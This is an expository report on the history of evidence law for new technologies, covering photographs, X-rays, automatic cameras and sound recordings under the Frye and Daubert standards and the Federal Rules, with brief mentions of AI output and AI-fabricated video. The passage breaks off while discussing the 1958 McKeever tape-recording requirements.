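# How Long Courts Took to Settle Evidence Standards for New Technologies, from Photography to AI

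## How courts decide what evidence may be heard, and how to date a standard

The law of evidence governs what a jury, or a judge sitting without one, may consider when deciding the facts of a case. Most of it developed around signed documents and witnesses who swear an oath and answer questions, and it fits less easily with machines that record or measure things. Judges have had to work out what a party should have to prove before a jury sees photographs, sound recordings, computer printouts, DNA profiles, the contents of seized phones and now the output of artificial intelligence. The time this took varies a great deal by technology, and comparing the delays requires some legal background and a set of fixed dates. The law below is mainly that of the American federal courts, which set out their tests in numbered rules.

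### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Admissibility is whether a judge lets the jury consider a piece of evidence. Weight is how much the jury believes the evidence once it is admitted. The proponent is the party offering the evidence, and the opponent is the party resisting it. The foundation is the testimony or documents that the proponent has to supply before the evidence can be admitted.

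Suppose two cars collide at a road junction, and the injured driver's lawyer offers a photograph of the junction and an engineer's opinion that the other car was doing sixty. The lawyer must authenticate the photograph, which means showing that it is what the lawyer says it is. It is normally enough for a local shopkeeper to testify that this is the junction and that the hedge was that high in June. The opponent can still argue that the lens makes the road look wider than it is, but that argument goes to weight, meaning how much the jurors should rely on the photograph. The dispute over the engineer's opinion is about reliability, meaning whether skid marks and a formula can yield a speed and whether this engineer used them properly. The judge checks this before the jurors hear the opinion because few of them can check the formula themselves, whereas they can compare a photograph with what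 the witnesses describe.

The two items also face different standards of proof. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the photograph need only produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is genuine. Under Rule 104(b), as the Supreme Court read it in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that it is. The engineer's opinion comes under Rule 104(a), so the judge must personally find that it more likely than not meets the requirements for admission, a standard the Court set in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). A judge who thinks a photograph has a 40% chance of being genuine should therefore let the jury see it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, but a judge who thinks a method has a 40% chance of being reliable must exclude the opinion.

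Rule 901 sets a low bar for authentication because of an old criticism of the common law, repeated in the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Authentication and Identification* (2011), that requiring formal proof cost the parties much time and money and was only a slight obstacle to forgers. The notes add that an item that meets the standard may still be excluded under another rule. For X-rays and computers, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the proponent authenticate evidence by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Authentication and reliability overlap here, since the proponent has to address whether the machine works, but only to the lower standard.

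Rule 104(a) has never stated its own standard of proof, and according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), some courts have applied the lenient test of Rule 104(b) to questions that belong under the stricter more-likely-than-not standard of Rule 104(a). Judge Jesse Furman's committee wants to write that stricter standard into the text of Rule 104(a), and the U.S. Courts opened the proposal to public comment in August 2026.

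### Why machine output fits the hearsay rule badly

Hearsay is a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the opponent cannot cross-examine an absent speaker, who may have lied, misremembered, misperceived or spoken imprecisely. A breath-test reading is also offered to prove a fact, the driver's blood alcohol level. But bringing the machine to court would not help, because it cannot take an oath or answer questions. For this reason, Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output.

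Machines can still mislead courts, for example through mistakes in their design, and the legal scholar Andrea Roth calls the ways they do so "black box dangers". In *Machine Testimony* (2017), she argues that courts have forced machine output into three existing categories: hearsay, "real evidence" like a knife or a torn coat, and part of the method behind a human expert's opinion. The category largely determines what a party must show before the court admits the evidence. A court that treats the output as hearsay will look for an exception, such as the one for business records; one that treats it as real evidence may require only authentication; and one that treats it as part of an expert's method will test its reliability. The choice of witness can therefore matter a good deal. A technician who merely pressed the button may get a result admitted without anyone having shown that the method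 works, a gap that pending federal proposals on AI evidence aim to address.

### The lie detector and "general acceptance"

The best-known American test for new scientific evidence came out of a murder case. In November 1920 someone shot Dr. R. W. Brown, the president of an insurance company, at his home in Washington. Nine months later James Alphonso Frye, whom the police had arrested on other charges, confessed. He then took it back, claiming he had confessed in the hope of sharing the reward money with a detective. *Frye's Backstory* (2014), a history in a journal of psychiatry and law, describes how his two young lawyers turned to William Moulton Marston after his alibi failed. Marston, a psychologist with a law degree, had devised a blood-pressure test for lying in 1915 and was eager to see a court use it. He tested Frye in jail, for no fee, and concluded that he was truthful.

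The theory was that lying takes effort, unlike telling the truth, and that this effort raises systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure at each heartbeat. A liar's reading would climb as the questions approached the dangerous point, while an honest but frightened person's would start high and then fall. The trial judge refused to hear Marston and also refused an offer to run the test in front of the jury. Accounts of his reasons differ. Marston remembered an objection that the test had taken place weeks before Frye testified, while a later historian wrote that the judge ruled that lie detection was not yet a matter of common knowledge.

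The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, and he appealed on this point alone. The appeal court decided the case in less than a month. Van Orsdel (1923), in *Frye v. United States*, wrote for the court that a scientific principle passes from the experimental to the demonstrable stage somewhere in a "twilight zone". Courts should admit testimony deduced from it only once it has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Marston's test had not gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. In an opinion of about two pages, Van Orsdel did not specify how many specialists must accept a principle before it meets this standard.

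Under the Frye test, courts wait for scientists to accept a technique before admitting evidence based on it. This spares judges from assessing techniques they do not understand, but it delays the use of sound new methods and can let in weak ones if everyone who practises them believes in them.

Most American courts still do not routinely admit results from the polygraph, the descendant of Marston's device. Police in Berkeley, California, took up lie detection in 1921, and investigators have used it ever since. By the count in *Frye's Backstory*, 29 states excluded polygraph results under any circumstances, 15 admitted them if both sides had agreed beforehand, and only New Mexico admitted them routinely. New Mexico's rule, which the state's supreme court quoted in *Lee v. Martinez* (2004), lets a trial judge admit, on certain conditions, a polygraph examiner's opinion on whether a witness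 is truthful. The state's appeal judges were still working out the rule's details in *State v. Stevens* (2025). Elsewhere, a New York court in 2010 and a federal appeal court in 2012 both kept out lie detection by brain scan, the first under Frye and the second under the standard that replaced it in the federal courts. Part of the resistance has little to do with error rates, since judges regard deciding who is lying as the jury's job.

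### From Frye to Rule 702

Federal and state courts widely adopted the Frye test. Congress then enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, and Rule 702 on expert witnesses did not mention the test. The rule let a qualified expert testify if specialized knowledge would "assist" the jury. Lawyers argued for eighteen years over whether general acceptance was still required.

The Supreme Court answered in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by families who blamed birth defects on the anti-nausea drug Bendectin. The trial judge had excluded their experts, who relied on animal studies and reanalyses of earlier data, because specialists did not generally accept those methods as proof of causation. The Court held that Rule 702 had not adopted general acceptance as the sole test. A federal judge must find that the expert's method is more likely than not reliable.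 The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, lists the five factors that the Court suggested:

1. whether anyone can test the method, or has;
2. whether it has been through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate;
4. whether standards control how people carry it out;
5. whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

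Frye's general acceptance test remains as one of five factors, none of them decisive. Under the old test, a judge could more or less check whether most experts in the field accepted a method. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, complained that the new test would turn judges into "amateur scientists". The lower court excluded the families' experts again under the new standard.

*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) allowed judges to reject a conclusion too far removed from the data behind it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tire, extended the judge's duty to all experts, including engineers as well as chemists. A 2000 amendment wrote the substance of these cases into Rule 702, requiring expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, reliably applied. The committee behind the amendment did not expect it to cause widespread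 rejection of expert testimony. Its note, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), records that such rejection had been "the exception rather than the rule" after *Daubert*.

Many courts failed to apply the amendment. They held that thin data or a badly applied method affected only the weight of an opinion, and they could quote *Daubert* in support, because the Court had also called cross-examination the proper answer to "shaky but admissible evidence". A further amendment corrected this on 1 December 2023, thirty years after *Daubert*, by putting the words "more likely than not" into the rule. It also requires that the opinion reflect what the method can support, and its note warns forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective. *Daubert* and the amendments bind only the federal courts. Many states have moved to a similar standard, but others keep *Frye*.

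### How a federal rule changes

Congress enacted the original Rule 702 by statute, but amendments usually go through the process under the Rules Enabling Act of 1934. The U.S. Courts' *Overview for the Bench, Bar, and Public* describes the stages of that process.

1. Anyone may send in a suggestion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, made up of judges, lawyers and academics with a Justice Department representative, decides whether to draft an amendment.
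2. The Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees for all the federal rules, decides whether to publish the draft. The public normally has six months to comment.
3. The advisory committee reads the comments and approves, revises or drops the draft.
4. The Standing Committee votes on the final text, usually in June.
5. The Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, considers it in September.
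6. The Supreme Court, if it agrees, sends the amendment to Congress by 1 May.
7. Congress has until 1 December to reject, change or delay it. If Congress does nothing, the amendment becomes law.

The official estimate for amending a rule is two to three years, though the committees can move faster in an emergency. The pending change to Rule 104 shows why the process tends to take closer to three. The advisory committee voted for it on 7 May 2026, and comments close on 15 February 2027. The committee next meets that April, according to the U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees*, and the Standing Committee meets in June. If every later body agrees at the first opportunity, the change will take effect on 1 December 2028. Most stages happen only once a year, so missing one by a few weeks can delay a change by twelve months.

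Amendments take longer when there is disagreement. The 2023 amendment took six years, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) by Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals. Capra traces it to a 2016 telephone call from a scientist who was reviewing forensic evidence for the White House. He drafted a separate rule for forensic experts, but the committee rejected it, partly because nobody could say exactly what "forensic" covered. The Justice Department then opposed a ban on overstated conclusions and suggested that the committee watch developments. "Monitoring and studies are where rule amendments go to die," Capra writes. By his account, only one evidence amendment since 1996 has passed over the department's objection.

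A court can move much faster once it has the right case, as happened in the Frye appeal. But it has to wait for someone to offer the evidence, lose and appeal, and its ruling binds only the courts below it. A legislature can act at any time, but nobody has to revisit a statute once it is passed. In 1854 the English Parliament let juries and experts compare disputed handwriting with a specimen, provided the judge was satisfied that the specimen was genuine. The drafters of Rule 901 later attributed this unusually high bar to prudence in breaking with precedent. American legislatures copied the wording. The drafters found no reason to keep the higher bar, and the federal rules dropped it in 1975, 121 years after Parliament introduced it.

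### Dating a standard

Five dates make the histories of different technologies comparable. The polygraph, odd as its career has been, shows how they work.

| Term | Meaning | The polygraph |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The year of the technology's first public demonstration | 1915, taking the date of Marston's test |
| First admission | The first documented case in which a court accepted the evidence | 1924, in Indiana, if Marston's recollection is right |
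| Settled standard | A test that most courts in a legal system apply without disputing which test applies | Exclusion, in most American states, with no single year |
| Codified standard | A statute or formal court rule written for that kind of evidence | New Mexico's rule, in force by 2004 |
| Reopening | A later dispute that unsettles a standard because the technology, or knowledge of its errors, has changed | None so far: the brain-scan cases left exclusion in place |

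A lag is the number of years from a technology's arrival to one of the later dates, and it means little unless that date is named. The polygraph's lag to first admission would be nine years, but its lag to general admission is already more than 110 years because courts still do not generally admit polygraph evidence.

Some of these dates are less certain than others. Trial rulings often leave no published opinion, so the first documented admission may come years after the actual one. Codification has an exact date, but courts settle on a standard gradually, and historians can reasonably differ by a decade over when most courts had stopped arguing about it. A settled standard can also exclude the evidence, as with the polygraph, and a standard settled in one legal system may still be disputed in another.

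The date a technology arrived is the most misleading one to use alone, because an invention can go on show long before it is cheap and common enough to be in use during events that end up in court. ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, went on public display in 1946, and the earliest computer case that the drafters of Rule 901 cited dates from 1965. Few businesses kept their accounts on a computer until well into that period, so courts had little to rule on for most of those nineteen years. Where practical use began much later than arrival, the lag should be measured from both dates, because only the years after practical use began can fairly count as the law's own delay.

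## Photographs, from the daguerreotype of 1839 to unattended cameras

In 1839 the French government bought the details of Louis Daguerre's process, which fixed an image on a silver-coated plate, and made them public. William Henry Fox Talbot announced a rival English process on paper the same year. In *The Pencil of Nature*, a book he published in parts from 1844, he wrote beside a photograph of ornate china that if a thief took the pieces, the picture would be "evidence of a novel kind". He left it to lawyers to guess how a judge and jury would respond to it.

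Police used photographs before lawyers did. The Paris police had daguerreotypes of criminals on file by 1841, according to *Ocular Proof* (Carter, 2010), a history of photographic evidence in American, British and Canadian courts. Early plates needed strong light and a still subject, so a camera could record a prisoner or a building but not a brawl or a collision. Some lower courts may have accepted photographs in the 1840s and 1850s, but the law reports do not record it, apparently because nobody objected. Apart from an 1852 report of daguerreotypes in French courts, neither legal nor photographic journals mentioned the use of photographs in court until the late 1860s.

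### Signatures and faces

The first photographic evidence in the American law reports consisted of copies of documents. Juan and José Luco claimed fifty to sixty square leagues of California under a grant that the last Mexican governor, Pio Pico, had supposedly signed in December 1845. The United States called the grant a forgery. A photographer named Vance gave a sworn statement and attached photographs of genuine seals, Pico's signatures and original documents. The trial judge, Hoffman, rejected the claim in 1858, so the photographs date from that year or earlier.

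In *Luco et al. v. United States*, the Supreme Court justices then compared the signatures themselves "by means of photographic copies" and fully agreed with the experts that the seal and signatures were false. Justice Grier delivered the opinion on 30 April 1860, although lawyers usually date the case to 1859, the year of the Court's December term. The case is a weak precedent because the photographs supported only one of ten grounds for rejecting the grant, and nobody challenged them, so the Court had no reason to say when a photograph is admissible. Later courts did not cite an earlier case, *United States v. Fossat* (1857).

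In *Marcy v. Barnes* (1860), Massachusetts's highest court allowed magnified photographs of a disputed signature, provided a witness first proved that they were accurate in everything but size and colour. In the fight over the will of Sylvia Ann Howland, whose estate was worth more than $2 million, photographers testified for both sides and contradicted each other, and one lawyer dismissed their pictures as "hearsay of the sun". A writer who signed himself J.A.J. answered in *The Legal Relations of Photographs* (1869) that hearsay is unreliable because a witness may repeat someone else's words wrongly, whereas a photograph reproduces exactly what the apparatus recorded. In 1877, however, the Texas Supreme Court held that the quality of a photographic copy depends on the materials and conditions of its making, and that a court could accept one only when the original was not available.

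English courts had meanwhile begun to use photographs of places and people. In 1861 both sides in a prosecution of a telegraph company submitted photographs of a road that its poles obstructed. In 1864, in *R v Tolson*, a bigamy trial that ended in acquittal, a witness to the first wedding identified the husband from a photograph. Mr Justice Willes told the jury that the photograph was admissible as "only another species of the evidence which persons give of identity" from memory.

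Identification was also the issue in the leading American criminal cases. In August 1870 burglars shot dead a shop clerk in Binghamton, New York, and two drowned men were found in the river a day or two later. Prosecutors tried to link the drowned men to the suspect, Edward Ruloff, by showing photographs of the bodies to people who had known them. New York's highest court approved this use of photographs in *Ruloff v. People* (1871), though it thought them slight evidence compared with the men's clothes and belongings.

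*Udderzook v. Commonwealth* (1874) arose from an insurance fraud. A man named Goss insured his life heavily, and his workshop near Baltimore later burned down. His brother-in-law, Udderzook, helped claim the insurance on the basis that a body found in the ruins was Goss's, but the insurers refused to pay. In July 1873 a second, mutilated body was found in a Pennsylvania wood. Prosecutors charged Udderzook with murdering Goss and used a photograph of Goss to identify the body as his.

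Pennsylvania's chief justice, Daniel Agnew, gave two reasons for accepting the photograph, and they lead to different rules. The first was that courts could take judicial notice of photography, meaning they could treat it as common knowledge that the process yields correct likenesses. Under that rule, the reliability of the process is enough to show that the picture is accurate. The second was that a court would accept a painted portrait that someone had proved to be a good likeness, so it should accept a photograph on the same terms, which requires a person to confirm the likeness. Agnew did not need to choose between them, because other evidence identified Goss.

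### The photograph as a kind of map

Courts settled on comparing photographs to painted portraits. In *Cowley v. People* (1881), a New York prosecution for neglecting a child called Victor, the court admitted one photograph of the boy taken before he entered the defendant's care and another taken two weeks after he left it. Witnesses swore that both were accurate, although a doctor added that the pose in the second hid how thin the child was. Chief Justice Folger held that a photograph does not differ in kind from a painter's picture. Jurors may use it as an aid once other testimony has shown it to be a correct likeness, and the opponent may still dispute it.

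Some judges took the opposing view. In *Franklin v. State* (1882), the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the use of a photograph of a murder victim's cut throat. Chief Justice James Jackson wrote, "We cannot conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun," and he considered the picture more accurate than anyone's memory.

The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin explained in *The Image of Truth* (1998) why Folger's approach prevailed. Buccafusco's *Gaining/Losing Perspective on the Law, or Keeping Visual Evidence in Perspective* (2004) sets out her argument. A photograph seemed able to prove a fact by itself, which threatened a system built on witnesses and left less for a jury to decide. Judges usually reason by analogy, and they already had a rule for maps, models and drawings, under which a witness swears that the map is right and the jurors use it to follow the testimony. Judges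 put photographs in the same class, which linked them to an accepted kind of evidence and kept the witness at the centre of the trial. Stressing the photographer's skill supported this approach, since a picture that depends on skill can be wrong.

Carter puts more weight on fear of trickery, which he thinks led courts in the 1880s to insist on a sworn witness. The dates fit Mnookin's account better. Folger compared photographs with paintings in 1881, five years before an American law journal published the best-known warning about faked photographs. Buccafusco accepts Mnookin's account of the judges but thinks the comparison came easily to them, because photographs follow the same rules of perspective that had made realistic painting look natural since the Renaissance.

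John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence, first published in 1904, stated the rule in its strictest form, that a photograph "is somebody's testimony" or it is nothing. Anyone who knows the scene, not only the photographer, can testify that the picture is a fair and accurate representation of it. In *Photographs as Evidence*, a survey for the *Central Law Journal*, Kenner (1905) called the need to prove accuracy "firmly settled" and knew of no decision to the contrary. Carter dates the American standard to the 1880s and the British one to the mid-1890s.

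Canadian appeal courts addressed the question much later. In 1936 New Brunswick's appeal court admitted photographs of a murdered man's burnt remains because two doctors testified to their accuracy, and considered it immaterial who had developed them. A Nova Scotia decision of 1967 set the conditions that still apply: a photograph must be accurate, fair and not intended to mislead, and verified on oath by someone able to do so.

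Treating photographs as illustrations of a witness's testimony left it unclear what jurors should do when a photograph showed something the witness never noticed, or contradicted what the witness remembered. Siegel observes in *The Similitude of the Wound* (2011) that in practice lawyers, juries and many judges went on treating photographs as independent proof. Later experiments suggest that pictures also affect jurors in ways that a spoken description may not. In 1936, Ontario's chief justice said it was "not believable" that police photographs of a raped and murdered woman had prejudiced a jury. When psychologists tested this with mock jurors in 1997, those who saw graphic photographs were more likely to convict.

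### Ghosts, retouching and moved stumps

Nineteenth-century lawyers knew that photographs could deceive. In 1869 the New York authorities prosecuted William Mumler for cheating customers with portraits that appeared to show a dead relative hovering behind the sitter. Warburton, in *The photographs worth far more than a thousand words*, calls him one of the foremost spirit photographers. Photographers explained to the court several ways of producing such a ghost. The judge suspected a trick but let Mumler go because the prosecution had not proved which trick he had used, or that he had used any. The hearing showed how hard it could be to prove a particular photograph false, even when experts knew how to make one like it. The admissibility of photographs was not at issue, since the pictures were the alleged fraud itself.

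Two years later a New York judge hearing another dispute over a will said that a court would have to check the lens, the angle, the sensitivity of the plate, the focus and the photographer's skill before relying on a photograph. "The Photograph as a False Witness", an article that the *Albany Law Journal* reprinted in 1886, described how photographers misled viewers through framing, choice of lens and plates that registered only some colours. Its author warned that the sun might not lie, but "the liar may use the sun as a tool".

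By 1905 retouching had almost dropped out of the legal discussion. Kenner did not mention it and was interested instead in changes to the scene between the event and the photograph. In an Indiana case, a horse had taken fright at a stump in the street. Someone then rolled the stump into a vacant lot, and someone put it back before the photographer came. The court accepted the picture because the plaintiff swore that the stump was back where it had been. An Illinois court rejected photographs of a railway crossing, partly because the leaves had fallen in the two months since the accident, but a Connecticut court thought that a witness could explain missing leaves.

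The rule dealt with fakes indirectly. Someone who offered a retouched photograph needed a witness willing to swear that it was accurate, and the other side could cross-examine that witness. This worked as long as somebody had seen what the picture showed.

### X-rays, which nobody could check by eye

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and by 16 January 1896, according to the curator Corey Keller, the *New York Times* had run the headline "Hidden Solids Revealed!" Before the end of 1896, Judge Lefevre of Colorado had admitted X-ray photographs in *Smith v. Grant*, a malpractice suit over a broken thigh bone. No witness could swear that the pictures matched what they had seen, because nobody had seen inside the patient's leg. Lefevre relied on the method, which he called "a process known and acknowledged as a determinate science". His reasoning was close to the general acceptance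 test that Van Orsdel formulated in *Frye* 27 years later.

Other courts soon admitted X-rays too. A Tennessee court admitted one showing that a man's broken leg bones had overlapped as they healed, and a New York court let a murder defendant use one to argue that a lump of metal in the victim's head was a whole bullet, not a fragment. The Illinois Supreme Court considered what testimony was needed to admit an X-ray in the case of a tram passenger who said that a collision had displaced his heart. The man who took the picture testified that he regularly made X-rays for physicians, that he had taken and developed this one, and that it was accurate. He had never seen the heart, so he could only have meant that the process was sound and that he had carried it out properly. A defence expert called the picture nearly worthless. The court said this criticism would not have justified excluding the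 picture, which left the jury to weigh the two experts' testimony.

By 1896, courts were therefore admitting pictures on proof of the process that made them. The practice remained limited to X-rays, which Kenner classed with photographs as "secondary evidence" without mentioning that they lacked the usual witness, someone who had seen what the picture showed.

### Cameras that took the picture alone

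Ordinary photographs reached the same point half a century later. Collier set out the two competing theories in *Evidence-Admissibility and Weight of Photographs* (1964). Under Wigmore's theory, a photograph is a witness's "pictured expression" of what the witness saw, so a picture of a burglar who tripped a hidden camera in an empty building is worthless as evidence. Collier called the alternative the "independent witness" theory, and courts now usually call it the silent witness doctrine. Under it, a photograph can prove what it shows once someone has shown that the process was reliable and that nobody has tampered with the result.

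California's Court of Appeal accepted the second theory by implication in *People v. Doggett* (1948). The evidence was photographs of a sexual offence that a husband and wife had apparently taken of themselves at home, and no eyewitness could vouch for them. The landlord identified the pictures, and an expert testified that they were neither composites nor fakes. In *State v. Tatum* (1961), the Washington Supreme Court approved the use of a picture as evidence from a shop camera that photographed each customer with the cheque being cashed. The clerk could not remember the customer but recognised the shop in the background, and a representative of the camera's distributor explained how the camera worked.

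In *People v. Bowley* (1963), the California Supreme Court openly adopted the doctrine, although the prosecution lost. A woman testified that she and the defendant had committed an illegal sexual act, and she vouched for a film of it. California did not allow a conviction on an accomplice's word alone, so the court had to decide whether the film could corroborate her testimony. Under Wigmore's theory it could not, because the film would be part of that testimony. The court held that a film can be evidence in its own right, but that this one could not corroborate her account because she was the only person who had vouched for its accuracy. Collier compared the prosecution's position to lifting itself by its bootstraps. An expert on the film itself, like the one in *Doggett*, might have saved the conviction.

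Bank robbery cases made the doctrine routine. Cameras spread through American banks after Congress passed the Bank Protection Act of 1968, and sometimes no witness had seen what they recorded. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), the robbers had locked the staff in the vault before the camera started. The federal appeal court upheld the admission of the photographs on testimony from people who had not been there. They explained how the film was loaded, what set off the camera, and how the film was removed straight after the robbery, stored and developed. Courts have since asked for similar evidence, showing that the camera worked, when and where it recorded, and who has held the images. Rule 901(b)(9), in force from 1975, supports this approach. English law reached a similar result in *The Statue of Liberty* (1968), a ship collision case in which the judge admitted film of radar echoes that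 a shore station had recorded with nobody watching.

Measured from 1839, the doctrine took more than a century to settle, but for most of that time there was little need for it. Automatic exposure was possible by 1878, when Eadweard Muybridge had a galloping horse trip the shutters of a row of cameras. Few people left such devices running in shops or banks before the middle of the twentieth century. Even in 1964, Collier thought that lawyers rarely tried to prove a photograph by expert testimony alone, and he found no case in which a court had excluded a photograph proved that way. Wigmore's authority may have discouraged some lawyers from trying, though the X-ray cases offered a precedent. Bank cameras gained general acceptance perhaps ten years after they arrived.

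Collier identified a weakness in the doctrine. When no witness saw the event, the court has to assume that cameras record real events, and the proponent need only show that nobody altered this particular picture. That assumption was safe in 1964 but is much less safe now that AI can fabricate video.

### Digital photographs and enhancement

Digital cameras revived doubts about photographic evidence in the 1990s. A digital image has no negative to compare it with, and anyone with ordinary software can alter one. Some American scholars wanted courts to exclude digital photographs unless there was incontrovertible proof of their accuracy, and others wanted legislation because they thought judges too slow. In 1998 a committee of the British House of Lords advised against special rules, preferring better-informed judges and secure audit trails kept by the police. Buccafusco pointed out that critics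 now treated film as trustworthy, although earlier critics had raised the same objections to film.

The courts mostly sided with the committee. In 2010, Carter found no significant case in Britain, Canada or the United States that challenged the admissibility of an ordinary digital photograph. A witness vouched for it as before. Scholars reopened the question more than judges did, and it became a real legal issue only where someone had used software to bring out detail the eye could not see in the original.

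*State v. Swinton* (2004) is the leading case on computer-processed images. Alfred Swinton had been convicted of murder in Connecticut, partly on the evidence of bite marks on the victim's body. The exhibits included a photograph of the marks whose contrast had been sharpened with a program called Lucis, and overlays made in Adobe Photoshop that placed images of Swinton's teeth over the marks. Beyond testimony that the pictures were fair and accurate, the state's supreme court required evidence that the equipment was standard and in good order, the operators were qualified, the procedures were proper, the software was reliable and correctly operated, and the exhibit was properly identified as the output. The Lucis images met this standard because the witness who made them could explain the program and answer questions about it. The Photoshop overlays did not, because the dentist who presented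 them had not made them and could not say how the software worked. The court still upheld the conviction, judging that the error of admitting the overlays was harmless.

In 2017 a judge threw out the conviction after DNA from the bite marks excluded Swinton, and the dentist withdrew his opinion. The court had examined the software carefully, but the claim that a dentist could match teeth to marks in skin was weaker. Authenticating an image does not show whether such a match is reliable. The rules on expert evidence cover that question.

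### The dates

Courts first admitted photographs as evidence eighteen or nineteen years after the daguerreotype appeared in 1839, and American courts settled on a standard for them a little over forty years after that date. Photographs began to reach courts in practice only in the 1850s, and counted from the middle of that decade, the American standard took about twenty-five years to settle.

| Date | Photographs with a witness | X-rays | Automatic cameras |
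|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1839; in practical use in courts from the 1850s | 1895 | 1878; common in banks from about 1970 |
| First admission | United States, 1857 or 1858; England, 1861 | United States, 1896 | United States, 1961, for a shop camera |
| Settled standard | United States, 1880s; Britain, mid-1890s; Canada, between 1936 and 1967 | United States, by about 1905 | United States, late 1970s |
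| Codified standard | United States, 1975, in general rules on authentication and originals | The same rules | Rule 901(b)(9), 1975, in general terms |
| Reopening | 1990s, over digital images; 2004, over enhancement | None comparable | AI-fabricated video |

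## Sound recordings, from the phonograph of 1877 to tape standards

Thomas Edison built the phonograph in 1877. According to *From Talking Machines to Music Machines*, a history of its early years, it was the first instrument that could both record sound and play it back. Others had already traced sound waves in soot, and researchers have since turned some of those tracings into audible breaths, according to Scientific American's *Edison may not have been the first to record the human voice*. Nobody could play the tracings at the time, so this report uses 1877 as the year sound recording arrived.

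### Noise, threats and a dying sailor

The earliest documented hearing took place in London in 1894, when householders near a company's generating station sought an injunction against the vibration from its engines. Professor Silvanus Thompson had set up a phonograph in several of the affected rooms and brought it to court to support his evidence. Scientific American's *The Phonograph as a Witness in a Nuisance Suit* (1894) describes Mr Justice Stirling leaving his seat, holding the listening tubes to his ears for a minute or two, and making a note.

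Most other early reports come from talking-machine trade magazines, which had an interest in a good story. Around 1900, The Phonoscope's *The Phonograph as a Witness* described a sailor in Los Angeles who did not know his attacker's name. He said into a doctor's phonograph that the red-headed man standing beside the bed had hit him, and died while still speaking. A Judge Coleman of the federal circuit court supposedly admitted the cylinder at the murder trial. A street killing would normally go to a state court, so the story needs better support than the magazine gave it. The same article quoted New York lawyers who distrusted the machine. One, Emanuel Friend, recorded a sentence about a murder on his office phonograph, then turned a screw to play it back first in a bass voice and then in a very high one.

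*Condemned by Phonograph* (The Phonogram, 1902) reprinted a New York newspaper's account of Lucie Belotte, a Paris singer who was recording a song when a man threatened to kill her unless she married him. The judge had the cylinder played, everyone recognised the man's voice, and he stopped denying the threat.

The owners of a Boston business block sued the Boston Elevated Railway over the noise of its trains and offered recordings made inside the building. Their lawyer argued that the phonograph was in the same position the photograph had once been in, and that a noise is very hard to describe in words. The judge admitted the recordings over an objection that the instrument was not yet advanced enough. The Talking Machine World's *Talking Machine as Witness* (1906) places the trial in a federal court, while The Edison Phonograph Monthly (1906) places it in the state's Superior Court and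 credits the recordings with winning the suit.

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled on phonograph evidence in *Boyne City, Gaylord & Alpena R.R. v. Anderson* (1906). A railroad wanted to run its tracks along a street opposite Anderson's hotel, and a jury set his compensation at $1,500 after hearing a phonograph reproduce the sound of trains near the hotel. The railroad appealed, partly because the jury had heard the recording.

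Justice Blair approved the use of the phonograph because the hotelkeeper had supplied "proper proofs". These had to show that the machine was a "substantially accurate and trustworthy reproducer" of the sounds, and that a witness had heard the sounds and testified to them. Courts already accepted testimony about telephone calls if a witness recognised the voice, and Blair thought the case for a phonograph was stronger because the jury could hear the sounds too. The rule resembles the one for photographs, in that the recording illustrates a witness's memory. Blair added that even if the trial judge had been wrong to allow it, such a "mild reproduction" could not have done enough harm to reverse the award, so his approval was not strictly necessary to the result.

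### Forty quiet years, then tape

Three of these cases concerned machinery, which makes loud, repeated noise and so leaves time to set up a phonograph. Conversation was much harder to record because early phonographs were bulky and people had to speak into them at close range. *Early Telephone Surveillance Recording* explains that Edison had hoped to record telephone calls but found the phonograph too insensitive. The first magnetic recorder, the telegraphone of the 1890s, recorded directly from telephone lines, but it never became common. Investigators who wanted to overhear a suspect hid a microphone and sat a stenographer at the other end of the wire, so the court received the stenographer's notes and testimony rather than a recording.

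Electrical recording on discs improved matters a little in the 1930s. In 1937, Minnesota's highest court allowed recordings of telephone calls as evidence. But courts had few such cases until magnetic tape arrived. German engineers developed tape recorders in the 1930s, Allied soldiers brought machines home after the war, and American broadcasters adopted them from about 1948. Roper (1960), in *Sound Recording Devices Used as Evidence*, described recorders that fitted under an armpit and microphones disguised as wristwatches. He listed cases about bribery, smuggling, barking dogs and a cement factory. Even so, only slightly more than half the states had reported any case.

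Tape also made forgery easier. An engraved groove is difficult to alter neatly, whereas anyone can cut tape, splice it, or erase it and record again. Roper noted that radio engineers routinely removed coughs and stutters and could rearrange whole sentences without a listener noticing. In *Tapping and Taping* (*The Spectator*, December 1959), Keppel told readers how to edit a recording at home by playing the original on one machine and recording it on a second, leaving out whatever they liked. The copy would have no splices, and he suggested that a small loss of quality helped to hide the joins.

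### The seven requirements

The best-known American list of safeguards for sound recordings comes from *United States v. McKeever* (1958), a case in the Southern District of New York. Thomas McKeever, a dockworkers' union agent, was tried on charges of extorting $100 a week from an export packing company run partly by two brothers, Jack and George Ball. After his indictment, he kept visiting the brothers and secretly recorded them. When George Ball testified, McKeever's lawyers wanted to play a tape to show that Ball had earlier told a different story. Ball recognised McKeever's voice on the tape but not his own.

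Judge Herlands ruled that the jury could not hear the tape until the defence had proved seven things at a separate hearing. Each requirement addressed a different risk. His list followed almost word for word the one in *Solomon, Inc. v. Edgar* (1955), in which the Georgia Court of Appeals had excluded a lawyer's Dictaphone recording of an interview.

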